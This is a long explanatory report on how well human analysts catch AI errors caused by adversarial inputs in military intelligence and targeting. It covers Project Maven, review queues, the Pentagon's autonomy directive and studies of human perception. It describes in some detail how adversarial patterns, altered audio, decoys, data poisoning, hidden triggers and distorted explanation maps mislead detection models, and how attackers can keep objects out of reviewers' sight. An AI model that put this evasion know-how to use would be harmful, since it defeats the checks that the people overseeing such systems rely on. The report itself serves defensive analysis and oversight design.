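# Human Analyst Review as a Check on AI Errors Caused by Adversarial Inputs in Intelligence Analysis

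## AI in intelligence analysis and the inputs made to mislead it

Intelligence services and armed forces collect far more pictures, recordings and radio signals than their staff can examine. AI software therefore goes through much of the material first, and human analysts check its reports before anyone acts on them. Analysts have to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a lorry labelled a tank because the light was poor. Services also count on them to catch mistakes that an opponent has caused on purpose. These are harder to catch because the opponent chooses the time and place and may have planned for the analysts as well as the software.

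Very few experiments have tested working analysts on deliberately corrupted material. Most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of soldiers using decision software and radiologists reading scans with the help of a program, engineers' tests of software without human users, and press reports of recent wars.

### What analysts do, and what software now does

An imagery analyst studies pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones. The analyst first finds things such as a missile launcher, a new trench or a ship that was not in port the day before, then identifies exactly what they are, and finally judges what they mean. American photo interpreters did all of this on film in October 1962, when they found Soviet missiles in Cuba. A signals analyst studies transmissions, which may be emissions from equipment such as radars or communications between people. When the transmission is a conversation,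 the analyst tries to determine who is speaking and what they are saying.

For decades, software for analysing imagery was brittle and worked poorly when the weather, light or terrain changed. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency for intelligence from imagery and maps, describes how that changed. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Maven's software located and labelled vehicles and equipment in the video, a function called object detection, and analysts moved from scanning everything to supervising. Pierson considers object detection mature, along with two other functions. Change detection compares a new picture with a known baseline and marks the differences, and persistent object monitoring follows a vehicle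 or vessel across space and time.

Speech software does similar work on intercepts. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes systems that scan hundreds or thousands of audio streams at once, pick out particular speakers and turn speech into text. Machine translation can then put the text into a language the analyst reads. Fusion software combines reports from cameras, radars and listening posts. Other programs rank sites or targets by priority, including the Maven Smart System, which the US military has used for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict.

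All these programs are decision aids, software that recommends an answer for a person to accept or reject. The items the software shows a person make up the review queue. Some newer systems chain several aids together. *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (The Star, May 2026) described a Chinese system in which a language model splits a request, such as an analysis of a port, into ship detection, vessel classification, dock analysis and traffic prediction. A reviewer who saw only the traffic forecast might miss an earlier error in ship detection.

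Adoption is uneven. Pierson complains that American analysts still scan most imagery by hand and treat automation as advice. She wants automated detection to be the default and manual scanning to be an exception that someone has to justify. Her claim that models outperform people deserves caution because she is an advocate, but her account of working habits is better evidence because she ran the work. If her recommendation is adopted, analysts who now search imagery themselves will mostly check what a program has found.

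### Adversarial inputs, as a reviewer meets them

An adversarial input is an image, sound, text or signal that an opponent has altered or staged so that an AI model misreads it. In a common example, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with an unusual surface pattern, and a computer vision program classified it as a rifle, though a person would see a turtle.

Engineers usually sort adversarial inputs by how much the attacker knows about the model. For a reviewer, it is more useful to sort them by what the reviewer receives, which takes one of three forms.

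The first is a misread scene, in which everything looks or sounds normal to a person and only the model is wrong. The turtle is one example. Another is a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating", which Zhang and colleagues altered so that a speech-recognition program transcribed it as "continue forward". The altered clip did not sound perceptibly different from the original. A reviewer could catch the error by playing the clip, but not by reading the transcript alone.

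*Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) states that users are generally unable to detect adversarial images. Human review can still catch the resulting errors, because a person can read a scene correctly without noticing the tampering. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that the turtle's pattern was designed to mislead the AI can still reject the label "rifle".

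A falsified scene, such as a decoy or a forged image, is worse for the reviewer because it may fool a person along with the model. Chopra (2026) describes a recent forgery in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, a report for the news agency AFP. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian daily, posted a before-and-after pair that it said showed American radar equipment destroyed at a base in Qatar. Researchers said the image was an AI-manipulated version of an older Google Earth picture of a base in Bahrain. One giveaway was a row of cars parked in identical positions in both pictures. Millions of people saw the forgery on social media. Chopra's account doesn't suggest that it misled an intelligence service, but it shows how small the signs of a forgery can be.

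Physical disguise poses the same problem. Defense One (2025) reported on Chinese military writing that recommends changing a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signature to match that of another type, in order to mislead AI-assisted reconnaissance. A reviewer who examines such a vehicle more closely is still examining the disguise, so they need evidence from a second source that whatever caused the first error could not also have corrupted.

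The remaining form is non-literal data, sensor output that does not resemble what people ordinarily see or hear, such as radar imagery, infrared imagery and plots of the radio spectrum. Specialists can learn to read some of it. Radar satellites produce grey pictures in which man-made objects tend to shine, and Zhang and colleagues judge that a trained analyst could tell one military vehicle from another in them, while a layperson probably could not. Other signals mean nothing to anyone until software has processed them, so the reviewer must use one program to check another. Zhang and colleagues also remark that the long training makes radar interpretation a tempting task to hand to AI. The same need for training means that few people could notice the AI's mistakes.

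There is no sharp line between inputs that mislead AI models and inputs that mislead human analysts. For instance, an opponent can transmit false echoes that show up in a radar image and mislead both the model and the specialist about the scene.

### Why officials and engineers expect a person to catch the error

Officials' argument for human review is largely about responsibility. Pierson writes that analysts in the American agencies answer personally for judgements that may influence military action. She compares this to radiology, where software makes the first pass over a scan and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. Personal responsibility settles who is to blame for a wrong report and gives the analyst a reason to look carefully, but a good decoy can still fool a careful analyst.

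McCoppin and colleagues, funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reason that adversarial images do not fool people in the way they fool neural networks, so adding a person may make the system more robust. This is a hope they did not test with analysts, and they list the comparison between analysts and automated detectors as an open question. They also warn that attackers can distort explanation maps, which are overlays that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to the model's answer. Reviewers rely on these maps to find tampering.

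Both arguments need four things to be true. The person sees the item, can perceive the truth in it, has time to do so, and is willing to disagree with the machine. Each condition matters only if the earlier ones have held, so the chances multiply:

share of errors caught = P(sees) × P(perceives) × P(has time) × P(disagrees)

where each probability after the first assumes that the previous steps succeeded. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step succeeds nine times in ten. Reviewers then catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the errors, or about 66 per cent, and a third get through although no single step looks weak.

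None of the four can be taken for granted. Zhang and colleagues based their study on an imagined near-future operation in which people review only positive detections, so they never see an object that the model misses. The scenario also assumes that the AI is needed because people can examine only a small percentage of what the sensors collect. An opponent can use up even that capacity by putting out many decoys. Perceiving the truth also gets harder as the question gets more specific. Pierson notes that general analysis often requires knowing only that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

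Analysts can disagree with a decision aid too little or too much. Automation bias is relying on the aid more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice when it is right. Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an analyst reports a decoy launcher as real because the software labelled it a launcher. An omission error is failing to act because the software raised no alert, as when nobody examines the wood where the real launcher stands.

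The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that reviewers detect and correct. It can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who rejected every item would score 100 per cent and be useless. It has to be reported with the number of false alarms, which are correct items that a reviewer wrongly rejects or marks as tampered with. The catch rate also depends on which errors are counted. Suppose the software sends 1,000 detections for review and 20 of them are wrong, a prevalence of 2 per cent. If reviewers correct 15 of the 20, the catch rate is 75 per cent. If the software also missed five launchers that never entered the queue, reviewers have caught 15 of 25 errors, and the rate is 60 per cent. A service can put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the queue to see whether reviewers find them. In daily work there may be no other way to learn the true number.

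### Confirmed attacks, and how feasible attacks are

No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed an adversarial attack on an AI system that an intelligence service had in operational use. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because both the service and its opponent would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the service may not know it was fooled. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the British Foreign Office published in September 2026, examined five scenarios and found that deliberate attacks are difficult to attribute and to distinguish from the ordinary malfunctions of fragile models.

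The closest published case seems to have involved no attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to signals intelligence and open-source data, and the article presents the episode as an example of the risks of combining such different sources. The system's output went to analysts before any boarding, but for a time they believed it.

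Zhang and colleagues set out to learn whether an attack would work outside a laboratory. In their scenario, one side looks for a valuable object with cameras, radar and intercepted communications, and the other side tries to hide it from the AI. In a first test on small everyday photographs, the attack cut the model's accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 per cent when the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18 per cent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

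The results were much poorer outdoors. The team used a drone to film a Jeep driving through desert and scrub, with and without printed patterns meant to confuse the detector. The patterns had cut detection almost to zero in a digital test, but on the real vehicle they worked only when the drone flew below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve them from higher up. The researchers estimated that a pattern might have to be at least the size of a football field to work from operational distances.

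They also calculate that even if the attack succeeded in 99 per cent of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would yield one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough to track the vehicle. They say this assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. But neighbouring frames of the same vehicle are nearly identical, so a model that misses it once may well keep missing it, and the gap between detections could be much longer.

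For radar, the team added simulated bright reflections to vehicles in the images. The detector's score for finding and naming objects correctly, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 57 to 32, then returned to 56 after retraining on such images. The reflections are also conspicuous, and an unexplained bright spot gives a person a reason to look.

The audio findings are the least comforting. A speaker-recognition program's accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 70 per cent under a sophisticated adversarial alteration, but to 56 per cent under plain static and 32 per cent under a loss of recording quality that can be too slight to hear. The sophisticated alteration did not survive radio transmission in the team's own trial, where even unaltered clips arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe. Zhang and colleagues cited newer laboratory work in which attacks succeeded over the air 70 to 100 per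 cent of the time, and acknowledged that attacks on speech systems could be approaching operational relevance.

Overall, the study concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies, and that combining several kinds of sensor reduces the risk further. The case is persuasive for physical camouflage against overhead cameras. However, the study left out tampering with data inside a network, which would avoid most of the physical difficulties. It also left out decoys, which would reach an analyst reviewing positive detections, whereas successfully hidden objects would not.

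*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2026, addresses "counter-AI" threats to AI-powered analysis of satellite imagery. It draws on research into physical camouflage and into hidden triggers planted in satellite-image models. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (He, 2025), an earlier conference paper for arms-control specialists by Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, distinguishes four threats. Model evasion covers the adversarial inputs described above. Data inference steals information about the training data, model extraction steals information about the model itself, and data poisoning corrupts the material from which the model learns.

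The work describes these attacks as potential ones, so it does not change the public record, but it widens the problem that RAND studied in 2022. Of the six defences it proposes, one concerns people and involves improving their knowledge and awareness. Poisoning shows why awareness of doctored pictures would not be enough. When the fault lies in what the model learned, every picture in the queue may be genuine, in which case a reviewer who searches them for signs of tampering will find none.

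## Where reviewers stand and which errors never reach them

Reviewers can correct only the errors they see. Before American forces strike something recorded on camera, several people normally examine the case for the strike, and nearly all of them work from material that an earlier person or program selected. They all have a chance to catch a false detection, but none of them sees a launcher that the software missed.

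### One item from sensor to decision

The US armed forces choose what to attack through a procedure called joint targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg News report, disclosed that the Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, so the newest public edition dates from 2018. The main steps are long established, but outsiders know about the screens people now use to carry them out mostly from descriptions of the Maven Smart System. Much of that information comes from demonstrations and documents by Palantir, the company that builds the system, and it is a better guide to what users can open than to what they do open when busy.

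An object detector first marks candidates in the image, gives each a label and a confidence score, and passes on those that score above a set threshold. If a launcher scores just below the threshold, everyone further along receives the same result as for an empty field.

An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, potential targets appear inside a yellow box on live drone or satellite video. This is the best view any reviewer gets, because the analyst can study the ground around the object, watch whether it moves, and notice that a supposed launcher has no tracks leading to it. A cropped picture of the boxed vehicle would leave out those clues, and a label and score alone would leave out the vehicle as well. Even in live video, the box draws the eye towards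 what the model found and away from the rest of the frame.

Staff next develop the target by building a file that records what the object is, exactly where it stands and why it matters to the enemy. Maven puts the object on a single map that combines drone video, radar, intercepts and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that staff previously spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting such data and 3 per cent analysing it, so the time saved is large. But the person developing the target may now start from an icon on a map. Users can move between sensors without leaving the platform, but they have to decide to open the video. An analyst who carried printouts from one terminal to another had to see each source separately,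 and would probably have noticed if one was missing.

Language models can put reviewers further from the original picture. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described them processing thousands of detections and finding patterns over time. An officer who reads in a model's summary that launchers have been moving north at night cannot tell from it which detections were doubtful or what the detector missed.

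The file then goes to vetting, which tests the intelligence behind it. Intelligence staff, often from other agencies, ask whether the object is what the file claims, whether the location is right and what harm a strike might do nearby. Of the steps after the analyst's first look, vetting comes closest to a fresh check for deception, but its value depends on which material the vetters examine. If they see only the written summary and the picture the first analyst chose, they are testing whether the file is consistent, and a consistent file can still be false. This may have happened before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a preliminary military assessment that pointed to outdated maps.

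In legal review, a military lawyer judges whether the strike would comply with the law of war and with the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. US doctrine treats this as part of validation, which also compares the target with the commander's guidance. The lawyer normally works from the file, which includes a summary, a map and an estimate of harm to civilians, and is not responsible for telling a real launcher from a plywood one. A lawyer can therefore reason correctly and still approve a strike on a misidentified object.

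Finally, a commander approves or refuses the strike. Klare describes commanders using Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. A user can then compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. Those transfers wasted time but put each detection in front of more people. CSIS recounts that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war cell that had drawn on more than 2,000.

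By this stage, a detection that an analyst confirmed despite doubts may look the same on the map as one that nobody doubted, unless the software carries those doubts forward. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, has voiced concern that approval could become a formality. Even a commander who reviews the detection carefully is still looking only at an icon on the map. When a target is about to move, staff may complete all these steps in minutes, and the first analyst's look at the video may be the only one.

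### The rules that call for human judgement

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The rule most often cited in support of this assurance, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is narrower. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

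CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. The 2023 text did not add it. There is also no agreed measure of "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 legal and policy analysis, recalls that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. That is a sensible reason to keep a general policy vague, but it leaves anyone who must set up a review without a standard to meet.

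The larger difficulty for decision aids is that the directive may not apply to them at all. It excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. A program that searches satellite pictures for launchers and sends its findings to intelligence analysts is therefore not covered. The same function can be covered when it is part of a weapon, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes finding potential targets, cueing them to operators and ranking the selected ones. Maven is hard to classify because its detections inform intelligence work that may never lead to a strike, but its users can also order strikes through it. *Just Security* argues that the focus on the weapon system itself is becoming harder to sustain, because AI in the Iran war is already used for advice on steps that come well before anyone aims a weapon.

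The directive binds the Department of Defense, which includes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency.

Where the directive does apply, its definition of failure includes spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt, AI that can withstand adversarial attacks, training that covers what an opponent might do to the system, and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. But it does not entitle operators to see the original picture or examine what the model discarded.

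The second omission follows from the glossary. In the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack. Missing a launcher also counts as a failure, because the system did not perform as intended, but it leads to no unintended engagement. The directive's central safeguard against error is therefore mostly a safeguard against commission errors.

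Decision aids outside the directive come under softer guidance. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call on staff to use appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for what AI does. A 2021 memo added six tenets, one of which encourages monitoring of systems in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress. The auditors surveyed the officials responsible for ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the tool continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, a service that doesn't monitor a detector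 in use is unlikely to notice that an opponent has learned to hide from it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but no updated text appears to have become public by October. The memorandum also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems. That policy may matter more than the directive to a reviewer of satellite imagery, because it covers more than weapons.

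The revised targeting doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating actions, and it envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A reviewer who is unsure and does nothing prevents the strike under the current arrangement, but would let it proceed under the future one. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war.

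Congress may add firmer requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also keep a repository of failures and near misses. The bill was still a draft in October. The records would help an investigator reconstruct what a reviewer saw before a mistaken strike, but they would help much less with a hidden launcher, because an error that goes unnoticed is not reported.

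### The gap in the queue

Every step after detection, including vetting, legal review and approval, works only on the items the detector passed on. These steps can remove an item from the list but are not meant to add one, so an object that the model missed will not be recovered within the imagery queue. An intercepted conversation or an agent on the ground may still reveal a missed launcher.

Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. On a normal day the model flags 90 of the launchers and, by mistake, 99 other vehicles, so the review queue holds 189 items. If an opponent then makes the model overlook 30 of the launchers it would otherwise have flagged, it flags only 60 launchers and the same 99 other vehicles, and the queue shrinks to 159 items.

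A perfect reviewer, who never mistakes a lorry for a launcher or the reverse, would reject all 99 wrong items in this queue, confirm all 60 launchers and recover none of the missing 30. The catch rate within the queue would be 100 per cent both before and after the attack. If missed launchers also count as errors, the rate falls from 99 out of 109 (91 per cent) to 99 out of 139 (71 per cent), but the service would not see this fall.

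The only visible change is a drop in confirmed launchers from 90 to 60. An analyst might suspect an adversarial attack, but might equally conclude that the enemy had moved 30 launchers elsewhere, as the enemy wants people to believe.

An opponent could instead induce 30 false detections by making the model mistake ordinary lorries for launchers. All 30 enter the queue. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors rejects 24 and passes six, which go on to target development and vetting, where somebody may stop a few more. Although this reviewer is much worse than the perfect one, six errors get through instead of 30.

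The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, and it is generous for well-made decoys, which could fool every reviewer who examines the same picture. The six false detections could also do more harm than the 30 missed objects, since a missed launcher stays where it is, while a false one may lead to a missile strike on someone's lorry. The comparison does show that the quality of the reviewer matters a great deal for catching false detections but makes no difference to hidden objects.

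An opponent can keep an object from reviewers even when the model detects it. If software ranks the items and reviewers work from the top until their shift ends, pushing a launcher from tenth place to nine-hundredth has nearly the same effect as removing it. If the queue contains only certain classes of object, getting the model to label the launcher "civilian lorry" keeps it out. To find out which errors reviewers can see, the person who sets up a review has to check where items drop out, including during the sorting and filtering after detection.

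### Looking outside the queue

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random selection of what the model did not flag. In the example, the 159 flagged vehicles leave 9,841 unflagged. Among these are 40 launchers: the 30 that the attack hid and the ten that the model misses on a normal day. If analysts draw 500 of the unflagged vehicles at random, they should expect to find

500 × 40 / 9,841 ≈ 2 launchers.

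The 500 extra items more than quadruple the reviewers' workload, yet 38 launchers remain undiscovered. About one in eight such checks would find no launchers, even during the attack.

The check is more useful as an alarm. Normally, only ten launchers are among the unflagged vehicles, and a daily check of 500 finds about one every two days. During the attack it finds two a day. Analysts would find two or more in about 61 per cent of checks under attack and in about 9 per cent of normal ones. A single bad day would prove little, but after a week of fresh samples the difference would be hard to miss, provided the service had recorded how many launchers its checks normally find. An opponent also cannot predict which vehicles a random draw will pick.

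The arithmetic assumes that there is a list of the 9,841 vehicles. This is realistic if the model detects every vehicle and only fails to recognise some as launchers. If the attack makes the vehicle vanish from the model's output, there is no such list, and analysts must sample patches of ground instead. Most patches will be empty, so finding each launcher will take more labour. Analysts must also be able to recognise a launcher in the images, which they could do if a printed pattern had confused only the software, but not if the crew had parked the launcher in a barn.

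Another remedy is to lower the alert threshold, so that the model also sends reviewers objects it is less sure about. This can be far more efficient than random checking, because the added items are ones the model nearly flagged. Suppose, again for illustration, that a lower threshold adds 841 vehicles to the queue and that 20 of the 40 missing launchers are among them. Reviewers then find one launcher for every 42 extra vehicles, compared with one for every 246 in a random check.

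Whether lowering the threshold helps depends on how far the attack reduced the launcher's score. A lower threshold will catch a launcher whose score fell just under the old one, but no threshold that leaves a manageable queue will catch a launcher whose score is close to zero. In field trials by Zhang and colleagues, printed patterns had far less effect on a real Jeep than on a digital one, which is a reason to expect that some physical attacks will be of the weaker kind. An opponent who learns that the threshold has dropped can try a stronger attack. A lower threshold also lengthens the queue, adding more lorries for every launcher and leaving more room for false detections caused by an opponent.

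Analysts can also search some of the imagery themselves, without seeing the model's output. This remedy depends least on the software but takes the most labor. A senior executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 people, and searching even 1 per cent would take about 310. The Pentagon collects far more imagery than this one company. Intelligence services did not search everything before AI arrived either.

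Specialists disagree about how much of this manual searching to keep. Pierson, as described earlier, would make it the exception. In the 2020 article *Human-On-The-Loop*, Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, most of them from the same agency, worried about automation that leaves people to "simply validate the results". They argued that analysts who look at less imagery will lose sensitivity to the faint signs that only long practice teaches. If they are right, dropping manual search would mean missing some launchers now and, in a few years, having fewer people able to find a launcher that the model had missed or recognise that a flagged one was false.

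Their evidence is thin. They did not test analysts before and after automation, but reasoned by analogy from London taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets is associated with measurable differences in the brain, and from people who remember routes less well when an app guides them. The worry is still plausible, and ignoring it could do lasting harm, since analysts learn to spot faint signs over years of examining imagery and a service could not restore that skill quickly. Pierson's objection is also sound, because analysts who spend the day scanning empty desert are not doing the work that only they can do.

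Much of the disagreement is about how much checking to do, and a service could settle between the two extremes. It could keep a small daily random check, mainly as an alarm, and have the same analysts search without the model's markings to stay in practice. When the check finds more missed launchers than usual, the service could lower the model's threshold and assign more people to search the areas where they stood. Nobody appears to have published the labour cost of such a scheme, or the share of imagery that analysts must search by hand to keep their skill. A service would have to learn both by trying the scheme, and should budget for the possibility that most checks will find nothing.

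## Whether analysts can see that an image misled the model

An analyst reviewing an image can notice that the model got it wrong either by seeing what is really there and finding that the label doesn't match, or by seeing that someone has tampered with the image. These abilities are separate, so an analyst can correct a wrong label without spotting the tampering, or spot a forged satellite picture without learning whether the radar in it is really in ruins.

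If a scene looks normal to people and misleads only the software, an analyst can catch the error by seeing what the image really shows. The analyst has to spot the fake if an opponent has forged the image or built a decoy, because the true content is missing. With radar and infrared images, an analyst without special training may be unable to do either.

### How often analysts are right on ordinary pictures

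Analysts make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive them, which roughly limits how many of a model's errors they can correct. The best-known comparison with software comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reported that the corps's people identified a tank correctly about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

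These numbers are from early 2024, and the software has probably improved since. Pierson's claim that models outperform people came two years later. The numbers and the claim could both be right, since they concern different models, tasks and years. A single percentage also doesn't show how many of the errors were tanks that people missed and how many were other things they mistook for tanks.

A person would correct 84 per cent of Maven's mistakes only if the person's errors were unrelated to Maven's. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures of tanks, Maven gets 400 wrong and a person working alone gets 160 wrong. If the person's errors are scattered at random, the person corrects 84 per cent of Maven's 400 errors, or 336. If all 160 fall among the pictures that Maven also got wrong, the person corrects only 240, or 60 per cent. Snow, haze and distance make a picture harder for both people and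 software, so the true figure for ordinary errors probably lies between the two.

An opponent's method of deception can raise or lower the share of the software's errors that analysts correct. If an alteration confuses only the software, the analyst can still clearly see a tank and might correct more than 84 per cent of the resulting errors. A good decoy misleads both, so the analyst might correct almost none. An average measured on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to either case.

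Services rarely publish such averages. Pierson complains that agencies hold AI to a higher standard than their analysts and expect it to be accurate, explainable and resistant to manipulation all at once. She uses this to argue for adopting the software sooner, but it is also a reason to measure how often analysts are wrong, which a service needs to know if it relies on them to correct a model.

### Scenes that look normal to people

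Military writers often assume that people will recognise adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a June 2022 essay from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, which advises NATO on air power, calls it essential to keep humans in or on the loop and expects people teamed with AI to recognise such inputs. McCoppin and colleagues, as described earlier, say that users generally cannot detect adversarial images. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a person who misses an alteration can still reject the label it produced.

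Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, expect specialists to easily see that a medical scan misled the model when the added noise is too faint to see, because the model's new diagnosis contradicts the unchanged anatomy. They did not test this.

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether alterations of this kind affect people at all, using ordinary volunteers and everyday photographs. The oldest well-known experiment is by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs so that a group of image classifiers would confuse, for example, a cat with a dog or a snake with a spider. Volunteers saw each photograph for less than a tenth of a second, followed by random patterns that interrupt the brain's processing of the image,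 and then pressed one of two buttons to classify it. They made more mistakes on the altered photographs. The same alteration did less harm when it was turned upside down, which added as much clutter without resembling the target class. The original alteration had therefore given people a little false information about the object, as well as making it harder to see.

The time limit matters because the same people could easily name the animals when they looked for longer. An analyst who glances at a cropped picture for a second or two is somewhere between these conditions.

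In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed volunteers pictures that software had labelled wrongly, many of which look to a person like static or abstract patterns. Each picture came with two labels, the software's answer and a random alternative, and volunteers had to guess which one the software had chosen. In the first experiment they guessed correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and 98 per cent of the volunteers did better than chance. People seem to have some sense of why the software went wrong.

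In *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and software was lower and more variable than the original result implied, and that it depended heavily on which pictures and alternative labels the experimenters chose. The original result is also less useful to a reviewer than it sounds, because volunteers chose between only two labels, one of which was the software's answer. An analyst who sees the word "lorry" beside a picture doesn't know that the answer is wrong, and has no short list that includes the right one.

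In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested people without a time limit. They took a photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers, and made two versions, each altered towards a different class. Volunteers then chose, for instance, the version that looked more like a cat, although neither looked like one. Their choices matched the alteration more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

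A bias that appears only when people must choose between two nearly identical pictures of flowers would not make an analyst report a cat. The experiments are good evidence that human vision and image classifiers share some weaknesses, but weak evidence that faint alterations would cause a trained person to misidentify a vehicle. They also don't show how people perform when the object itself is faint. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, a 12-metre launcher is only 24 pixels long. An analyst may have to distinguish two types of vehicle from a few of those pixels, so a small alteration could matter more than it does in a large photograph of a cat. Finding out would require testing analysts on overhead images.

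Seeing an image's true content helps only if the analyst can see enough of it. Spotting the alteration itself is harder, and engineers have tried to help by showing which parts of the image most influenced the model. McCoppin and colleagues describe a prototype in which users sort "cards" into a "poisoned" pile and a "benign" pile. Each card holds an image, its accompanying data and an explanation map, and a detection program learns from the users' choices as they sort. The researchers also suggest comparing the map with a prediction of where a person would look. If people would look at the gun barrel but the map highlights a patch of grass, the analyst should suspect the image.

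They reported no results from users and acknowledged ways the idea could fail. Attackers can distort the maps, as noted earlier, and can also attack programs that predict human attention. A patch of grass may be important for reasons unrelated to an attack, for example because vehicles of that type usually park beside a hedge. They left some questions open, including which attacks are "really invisible".

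### Printed patterns in overhead pictures

Physical alterations are easier to see because a camera has to capture them. A pattern painted on a roof can mislead software that works from satellite pictures only if it shows up in those pictures, where the analyst can see it too. Zhang and colleagues had this difficulty with their Jeep.

In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten examined how easy adversarial patterns are to spot. He works for IQT, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. He took ten patterns from two academic papers and digitally overlaid them on 1,667 satellite image tiles from an aircraft dataset, varying their size and position. He then trained a detector to find the patterns themselves and tested it on 1,029 further images. It scored 0.999, where 1 means it found every pattern with no false alarms. Van Etten doubts that patterns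 this easy to find should be called camouflage.

The result is more reassuring about known patterns than new ones, because the detector was trained on the same ten patterns it later had to find, and an opponent can design others. In other tests of software that screens satellite images for manipulation, strong results on a familiar benchmark did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar kinds of tampering or to images from a different source. Van Etten left open whether a stealthier pattern was possible.

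He tested only software, so how analysts would respond has to be inferred. Many published patterns are patches of garish colour that look out of place on an aircraft, and a person who studied the whole picture would probably see them. But an analyst could take a patch for a tarpaulin, a repair or a unit's markings without realising that it is there to deceive a computer. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since the analyst can still see that the object under the patch is an aircraft and correct the label. It matters if the service wants to learn that it is under attack, because an analyst who only corrects the label fixes one error and leaves the cause in place.

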